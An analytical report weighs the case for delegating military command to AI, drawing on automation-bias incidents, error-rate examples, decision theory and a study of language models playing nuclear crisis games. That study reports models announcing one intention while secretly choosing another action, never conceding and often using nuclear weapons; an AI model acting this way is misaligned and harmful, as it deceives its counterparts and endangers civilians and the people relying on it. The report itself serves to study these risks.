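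RUSI's *Trust in AI*, by Christina Balis and Paul O'Neill, supports human-machine teams but also accepts part of Dear's argument. Balis and O'Neill think that insisting on "meaningful human control" is no longer adequate, and that more oversight of the technology won't prevent misuse. They would instead change the training of commanders and the design of headquarters, so that officers know enough about their "artificial teammates" to challenge them. Their model of command is a flock of starlings moving together, which they prefer to Lawrence's kingfisher, an image of lone genius that Dear also rejects.

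The Alan Turing Institute's *AI Won't Replace the General* (2025) draws on published research and interviews with defence practitioners, lawyers and people leading AI adoption. It expects AI to change command posts, ways of operating and even military identity, but unevenly. The obstacles it identifies include technical limits, legal accountability and the role of private companies. These are good reasons to expect slow adoption, but weaker reasons to think that a general will still be useful once machines are better at the whole job, which is what Dear forecasts.

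Barry, Metcalf and Wilcox make a more direct case for what they call "strategic centaurs", senior leaders who use AI to think faster and more widely but still make the decisions themselves. The alternative is a "minotaur", in which the machine directs the people. They expect armies to drift towards minotaurs because speed wins tactical fights, and they accept that minotaurs may be appropriate at the tactical and operational levels. They want armies to resist the drift at the strategic level because they think data cannot fully capture the moral questions there.

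This leaves less disagreement with Dear than the word "centaur" implies. Both sides expect machines to take over much of the fighting, and both want people to set its purpose. They disagree over whether strategic leaders should also keep choosing how to achieve it. The Modern War Institute article gives Israel's Lavender system as a warning. The system kept a person in the loop, but the arrangement was already close to a minotaur. Lavender estimated how likely individuals in Gaza were to belong to an armed group, and analysts spent an average of twenty seconds reviewing each target, often checking only that the target was a man.

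### Faster decisions and friction

Even after a perfect decision, forces have to wait for fuel, ammunition, repairs and orders to reach them. If a staff takes 19 minutes to plan an airstrike, and arming the aircraft and flying to the target takes another three hours, cutting the planning to one minute shortens the whole operation by about 9%. Faster decisions matter much more to a ship with a missile a minute away, because deciding takes up most of the time available. Friction therefore weakens the speed argument more in larger operations.

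Communications are another source of friction. Richards and Arrington think AI could allow smaller headquarters that are easier to disperse and give off fewer signals for an enemy to detect. But they warn that spare people help a headquarters survive a cut network link or the loss of a section chief during a crisis. An army that replaces those people with software may have no one to do their work if the link fails and the software becomes unavailable.

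The American air campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, shows how speed can make bad data more dangerous. The Pentagon used the Maven Smart System, a program that combines intelligence from many sources, to identify priority targets and help choose weapons (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). US forces struck 1,000 targets on the first day. One was a primary school in Minab, where more than 150 people died, most of them children. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) gives outdated data as the likely cause. Investigators also found that an analyst's note had been missed and that databases were not connected, according to Los Angeles Times reporting cited in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

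It is still unclear how far Maven contributed to the school strike. According to CNN's sources, in an account carried by Egypt Independent, senior commanders bypassed warnings that intelligence on possible targets was badly out of date because they were in a hurry to supply targets. Dear could fairly reply that people made that choice, and that software could refuse to recommend a target until someone had updated its file. Palantir, which makes Maven, has since changed the system to recheck its underlying intelligence before recommending anything. This check might prevent a repeat, but it takes time, and commanders in a hurry may want to switch it off.

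A second incident in the same war nearly drew in China. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, revealed for CNN that a report circulating across the US military that spring had falsely described a Chinese ship in the Middle East as carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. American forces prepared to intercept the ship, according to four anonymous sources in the CNN story, cited in The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). An analyst had used a chatbot to assess intelligence about the cargo (Geo News, *AI-generated false intelligence nearly triggered US operation against Chinese ship*, 2026). Military aircraft were already in the air when officials found the mistake, and one source told CNN that it "almost started a war".

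Keating calls this a textbook case of automation bias. That is plausible, but the public accounts don't explain exactly how the analyst used the chatbot or how officials discovered the error. Jacquelyn Schneider, a wargaming expert at Stanford's Hoover Institution and a former Air Force intelligence officer, told him that bad intelligence officers had always failed to question their sources. She thinks AI makes it easier to be confident while knowing less about where the information came from.

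The incident is a stronger objection to speed than to machine command in general. The hours or days needed to prepare the interception gave officials a chance to find the mistake. A system that turned the report straight into an order would have removed that chance. Another machine might have checked the claim in seconds, but its check would have been little use if both machines relied on the same faulty information.

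Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, are more worried about how AI will affect commanders over a whole career. Clausewitz called a commander's ability to grasp a confused situation quickly *coup d'œil*. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat argue that officers develop it by making decisions, and will lose it if they spend their careers approving a machine's. They cite research in which people accepted automated recommendations 60–80% of the time even when these were demonstrably wrong. They also worry that armies using similar models will share the same blind spots. Their remedies include teaching officers to challenge AI advice and keeping procedures that work without it.

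Dear would doubt that this intuition was ever as good as generals believe, and nobody has measured how much of it AI would erode. But a commander who has lost the skill will struggle whenever the machine fails, and Dear expects failures to continue in war. An army that wants its officers to be able to take over has to let them practise, even if the machine would usually do better.

### What Dear concedes

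Dear expects friction to last, and he also accepts that speed will not give either side a lasting lead if both have the same technology. He takes this from Azar Gat, a historian of war, who calls it the "Red Queen effect" after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to keep running to stay in the same place. Attack or defence may gain an advantage for a while, but the other catches up. This fits Dear's expectation that wars will be long and a knock-out blow almost certainly impossible. Even a state whose territory has been overrun could fight on as an insurgency that machines help to direct.

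These concessions don't defeat the speed argument, because a state may have to automate to avoid falling behind. Both sides could take people out of the loop, gain no advantage over each other, and be left with less time to catch errors. That gives them a reason to agree on limits, though each would worry that the other was cheating. The concessions do make speed less important for political leaders, who will usually have time to think before their largest decisions if wars last for years.

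Dear makes one exception, for a war in which only one side has superintelligence. He thinks that side would be "all but assured of victory". Its lead in research might also grow so quickly that no other country could ever catch up, and he is unsure how long rivals would have to force it to share the technology or to destroy it. But he also argues that a country outmanoeuvred by a superintelligent machine could still launch its nuclear weapons, "even if only out of spite". The side with superintelligence could therefore lose its cities to a nuclear-armed enemy even if it won every battle, unless it found a way to disable the enemy's arsenal, which Dear does not rule out.

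## Who sets the aims, and the objection from political judgement

Somebody has to tell the AI what counts as winning, because a state that wins every battle but loses its cities has failed. In his 2024 paper, Dear leaves that job to governments, along with setting limits and settling the trade-offs that arise during the war. For example, a government might order its forces to hold a city without crossing a neighbour's border. If the AI's output shows that the forces cannot do both, the government chooses which order to drop.

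Dear describes this arrangement in two ways that are hard to reconcile. He predicts "machine-leadership in all decisions", but the paper ends with a world "directed, commanded, by humans, but managed by machines". Perhaps he means that people keep the authority but usually accept the machines' decisions. But he also thinks it too risky to take authority away from a superintelligent machine, and he expects its advice to be "weighted heavily" even when people set the limits. Leaders could then keep real command only by being willing to overrule the machine, which would mean taking the risk Dear warns against.

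Dear puts the chance that AI will remain a servant at 95%, but an obedient machine could still make nearly all the decisions. His forecast also leaves a one-in-twenty chance that AI won't remain a servant, which is high for something that runs a country's wars. In pandemic control, Dear expects people to give up more than management. He predicts that fear of engineered diseases will lead humanity to hand this field to superintelligent machines, "yielding human agency in return for global safety".

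### When the machine makes fewer mistakes

Dear bases his moral case for delegation on the error-rate test he proposed to the Lords committee. On the Janes podcast he imagined an armoured vehicle whose software looks for enemy fighters, under rules of engagement that people set beforehand. The software may not be able to explain why it picked someone out, but a soldier under fire often can't either. If the machine makes fewer wrongful strikes and misses fewer real targets, he says, "we have a moral obligation to delegate authority to machines".

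An invented example shows how far this rule applies. Suppose a soldier and two machines each face the same 1,000 encounters, 100 with attackers and 900 with harmless people. The soldier misses 20% of the attackers and wrongly engages 10% of the harmless people. Machine A halves both rates. Machine B misses 5% of the attackers but wrongly engages 12% of the harmless people.

| | Attackers missed | Harmless people engaged | Total errors |
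|---|---|---|---|
| Soldier | 20 | 90 | 110 |
| Machine A | 10 | 45 | 55 |
| Machine B | 5 | 108 | 113 |

Dear's argument for Machine A is strong. The machine does better than the soldier whichever kind of error matters more, provided that the trials resemble real combat and the machine's individual mistakes are no worse than the soldier's.

His rule gives no answer for Machine B, which catches 15 more attackers but engages 18 more harmless people. The totals of 110 and 113 don't help, because adding the errors together treats them as equally bad. Suppose each missed attacker kills two soldiers and each wrongful engagement kills one civilian. Machine B would then save 30 soldiers but kill 18 more civilians. An army that values all lives equally would choose the machine, but one that counts a civilian's death as twice as bad as a soldier's would count the 18 civilian deaths as 36, more than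 the 30 soldiers saved, and keep the soldier. More trials would make the estimates of deaths more reliable, but they would not show which army was right.

Error rates also omit some of what soldiers do. Harry Kemsley, the podcast's host, described a young man who ran at a checkpoint with a metal toy gun. The soldier on point walked up, cuffed him round the ear and sent him away. A test that recorded only whether the soldier fired would not measure the skill in that response. Sean Corbett, Kemsley's co-host and a former senior intelligence officer, also raised the problem of proportionality, the legal rule that the expected military advantage must justify the likely harm to civilians. A machine that identifies a target correctly may still break this rule by attacking it.

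### Why prediction needs values

The economist Avi Goldfarb and the security scholar Jon Lindsay make this point more generally in *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), arguing that AI makes people more important in war because easier prediction raises the value of good data and clear judgement. They use "prediction" to mean filling in missing information and "judgement" to mean deciding which outcomes matter and how much. The National Interest's *Artificial Intelligence And the Human Context of War* illustrates the difference with an umbrella. AI can forecast rain, but a person has to decide whether staying dry is worth carrying one.

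In decision theory, the best action is the one with the highest expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose a hypothetical offensive has a 70% chance of recapturing a province and a 30% chance of failing, and waiting has a value of zero. If success is worth 10 and failure is worth −20, attacking is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1, so the government should attack. If failure is instead worth −30, attacking is worth −2 and the government should wait, even though the forecast is the same.

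Goldfarb and Lindsay compare prediction and judgement to bread and butter, because people want more butter when bread gets cheaper. The idea draws on a model in *Prediction, Judgment and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2018), in which a decision-maker chooses between a safe action, whose payoff is always the same, and a risky one, whose payoff depends on the situation. Judgement means working out the possible payoffs, which takes effort. Better prediction makes that effort more worthwhile, but only if judgement is not too difficult, and Goldfarb and Lindsay call judgement in war "notoriously difficult". The economics alone therefore doesn't guarantee that better prediction will make a commander's judgement more valuable.

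Their account of what people should do is surprisingly close to Dear's. In an earlier essay, *Artificial Intelligence in War*, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020) describe military judgement as setting "positive objectives and negative limits". They also accept that if people can define in advance exactly when each action is right, a machine can apply that judgement to many cases. They expect this to work in logistics and administration, where data are plentiful and goals are clear. In intelligence and planning, where data are plentiful but judgements are harder, they think people and machines should work together. They consider automation risky where goals are clear but data are poor, as in some targeting. In strategy and command, where data are sparse and judgement is difficult, they give people the advantage.

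Dear places judgement with governments, whereas Goldfarb and Lindsay expect AI to spread it through the ranks. A government can order its forces to protect religious sites, for example, but it can't anticipate a mortar team firing from beside a shrine during a funeral, so somebody nearby has to decide what the order requires. Goldfarb and Lindsay think even junior soldiers will need to understand local politics and judge whether the machine's data still fit the situation.

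### A reply on Dear's behalf

This report assembles the following reply to Goldfarb and Lindsay from several of Dear's texts; he has not given it himself. He could agree that machines need objectives, since he leaves those to governments, but argue that human judgement is less impressive than it sounds. On the podcast he described Michael Gazzaniga's experiments on patients whose brain halves had been surgically disconnected. When a patient responded to a picture shown only to the right half, the left half, which controls speech, made up a plausible explanation. Dear thinks commanders also invent reasons for decisions they don't fully understand.

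Machines might then learn people's values by observing them. Dear expects future systems to estimate an enemy's will to fight from leaders' eye movements and voices and from citizens' purchases and travel. A government could use the same methods to learn what its own citizens would accept. Judgement would then become another kind of prediction. This fits his claim to MPs that judgement will be the next human ability that machines surpass. The theory in *Prediction and Judgment* doesn't rule this out. According to passages quoted by OODA Loop, a website on strategy and risk, the logic of decision can work through "organic, organizational, or technological components".

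The reply succeeds against the claim that machines can never represent human values, but it is weaker as a case for letting machines choose the aims of a war. A system that learned from leaders' past choices would also learn the biases Dear complains about, and correcting them would require a standard for judging which choices are better. A forecast that 60% of citizens would tolerate a war doesn't show that the war is justified. Dear himself told Janes that machines will perform at a superhuman level "as long as you can tell it what to optimize against", which he called "a fundamental challenge".

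### Political aims and the decision to go to war

Corbett described to Janes a case in which Vladimir Putin, some years on, is still losing troops heavily in eastern Ukraine, and an algorithm calculates that he can win only with tactical nuclear weapons. That might be correct on the battlefield, but using them would have enormous political consequences. Dear could answer that Putin had given the machine too narrow an aim, and that a better one would include the risk of nuclear retaliation and the loss of allies. That is true, but in Dear's scheme Putin sets the aim, so a better machine would make a reckless leader more effective without making his aims any wiser.

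Peter Layton makes a different objection in RUSI's *Human-Machine Teaming’s Shared Cognition Changes How War is Made* (2025). War is a contest of wills, and he argues that AI has no will and arguably cannot understand one. He expects machines to favour attrition, because they can count destroyed equipment more easily than they can estimate what would make an enemy commander panic. In Gaza, Israel's Lavender system found low-ranking fighters more easily than senior commanders, and these fighters came to dominate the target lists. If Layton is right, this is a serious problem for Dear, who thinks the whole purpose of war is to change behaviour. But Israel's leaders also chose how to fight in Gaza, so the case doesn't show that the software pushed them towards attrition. Layton admits that a similar effect in Ukraine is "conceivable, but unprovable".

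Erskine and Miller (2026) point out in *Computer says, “war”* that a state has to justify going to war to its own citizens and to other countries. If its leaders relied on a system they could not explain, they might be unable to give their real reasons, however good its predictions were. If the war proved illegal, investigators would struggle to establish who was responsible. Dear's complaint that human commanders are opaque too doesn't fully answer this objection. Parliament can question a minister and dismiss a government, even if the minister's account is partly invented, but it can't hold software responsible in the same way.

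Erskine and Miller also doubt that keeping a person in the loop is enough. The United States has 18 intelligence organisations, and a president might receive competing recommendations from systems that different agencies had built. Automation bias could then reduce the president to endorsing whichever answer carried the most authority. Dear's proposal to weight machine advice heavily would increase that risk.

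They go too far when they deny that language models can deliberate or exercise judgement at all, since Dear's forecast is about how well the systems decide. But their argument about legitimacy doesn't depend on that claim, because even a machine that chose wars wisely would leave citizens without a decision-maker they could question or remove.

### Nuclear crises between AI models

Kenneth Payne, a strategist at King's College London, has tested how AI models behave when they make the political decisions themselves. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

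On each turn, a model assessed the situation and forecast its opponent's next move. It then announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The options were described in words, so the models had to infer which were more extreme. Occasionally, the simulation replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one, to represent an accident or an unauthorised attack. Only the side whose action was replaced was told.

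| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used tactical nuclear weapons | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threatened strategic nuclear attack | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |
| Won, no deadline | 100% | 25% | 0% |
| Won, with deadline | 33% | 38% | 75% |

Each model played 14 times, counting both sides of its game against itself, so Gemini's 7% is a single case. Gemini chose all-out war deliberately. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because a simulated accident escalated a choice that was already extreme.

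No model chose any of the eight options involving concession or surrender. The most accommodating action any model took was a return to the starting position, which accounted for 6.9% of choices. Deadlines also changed behaviour sharply. GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games and lost all of them against other models, but it used tactical nuclear weapons in every game where it faced defeat by a fixed turn.

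The models reasoned about their opponents' will to fight, which counts against Layton's claim that machines can't understand it. Claude's forecasts in open-ended games were off by an average of only 85 points on a scale up to 1,000. But the models could be badly wrong when an opponent's behaviour changed. In one game with a deadline, Gemini relied on GPT-5.2's record of bluffing and predicted a conventional attack. GPT-5.2 instead chose a wider nuclear campaign, which an accident turned into all-out war.

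In the study, the same model looked cautious or reckless depending on whether the scenario had a deadline. A government that tested it only in open-ended crises would have learned little about how it would behave when time was short, which is a reason for caution about Dear's argument. The results don't show that AI would start a nuclear war if a government put it in charge. The models played fictional leaders, some scenarios warned that backing down could lose allies, and every game produced a winner, so a losing side had little reason to settle. Newer models may also behave differently.

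### Thresholds for giving up

No side surrendered in Payne's games, which is relevant to Dear's idea of a threshold for giving up a war. He took the idea from AlphaGo's resignation against Lee Sedol, and he thinks that both sides in the Korean War stopped fighting while their chance of winning was still well above zero. AlphaGo could resign because its designers had given it a rule for doing so, but a state would have to choose its own rule.

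That choice again depends on values. Suppose that defeat would leave a state no worse off than settling now. It should fight on only while the chance of victory, multiplied by the extra value of victory over a settlement, exceeds the losses from further fighting. If those losses amount to 20, the chance of victory must exceed 20% when victory is worth an extra 100, but only 5% when it is worth an extra 400. A machine can estimate the chance of victory and many of the losses, but a government must decide how much the disputed territory or its own survival is worth.

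An enemy could also exploit a fixed threshold. Dear expects each side's machines to estimate the other's threshold and to manipulate perceptions of the war. If an enemy knew that a state would stop fighting when its estimate fell to 20%, it could feed that state's systems false evidence of collapsing morale. Goldfarb and Lindsay likewise expect opponents of an AI-enabled force to attack its data and its political cohesion. A government would therefore need to check why the estimate had fallen before it gave up, which is a reason to keep the final decision with people.

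Dear expects nuclear weapons to remain the strongest deterrent even in an age of superintelligence. He doubts that any machine could talk a nuclear power out of retaliating. He thinks nuclear use would most likely come from a miscalculation during a conventional war. Payne's games show how machines might make such a miscalculation more likely. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opposing model de-escalated only 25% of the time, and after the use of tactical weapons or worse, only 18%.

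Governments have so far refused to let machines decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control of that decision, and Britain, France and the United States had made a similar pledge in 2022. These commitments fit Dear's division of roles, but they cover only the final decision to use nuclear weapons. If machines run the conventional war, their decisions will help determine whether a leader ever faces that choice. Erskine and Miller add that better surveillance could expose mobile missiles and submarines, and leaders who feared losing them might want to use them early.

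### Orders written before the war

James Lacey, a professor at the Marine Corps War College, would have people make nearly all their judgements before the fighting starts. In *Humanity's Last Order*, his essay for Small Wars Journal, people still decide whether to start a war, though defences respond to an attack without waiting for a human decision. The machines then follow a statement of the commander's intent that may run to tens of thousands of pages. AI and staff officers would develop the statement through thousands of simulations and keep updating it in peacetime. Lacey thinks the machines would carry it out "without moral or humane considerations", so its writers would have to include every moral limit they wanted.

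Dear lets people intervene more than Lacey does once a war has begun, because leaders can still accept or reject trade-offs above the tactical level. Lacey allows no such intervention in the decisive early battles, so his plan depends on people being able to specify their judgement fully in advance, which is Goldfarb and Lindsay's condition for automating it.

One of Lacey's own examples suggests that they can't. If losses in the Taiwan Strait became too heavy, he writes, AI agents might abandon operations there and look for better opportunities elsewhere. That could be sound military advice, but it could also mean abandoning Taiwan. A president might accept terrible losses to avoid that, or might decide during the fighting that Taiwan was no longer worth the losses. The plan's writers could try to record the president's view beforehand, but the president may not form that view until the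 losses happen.
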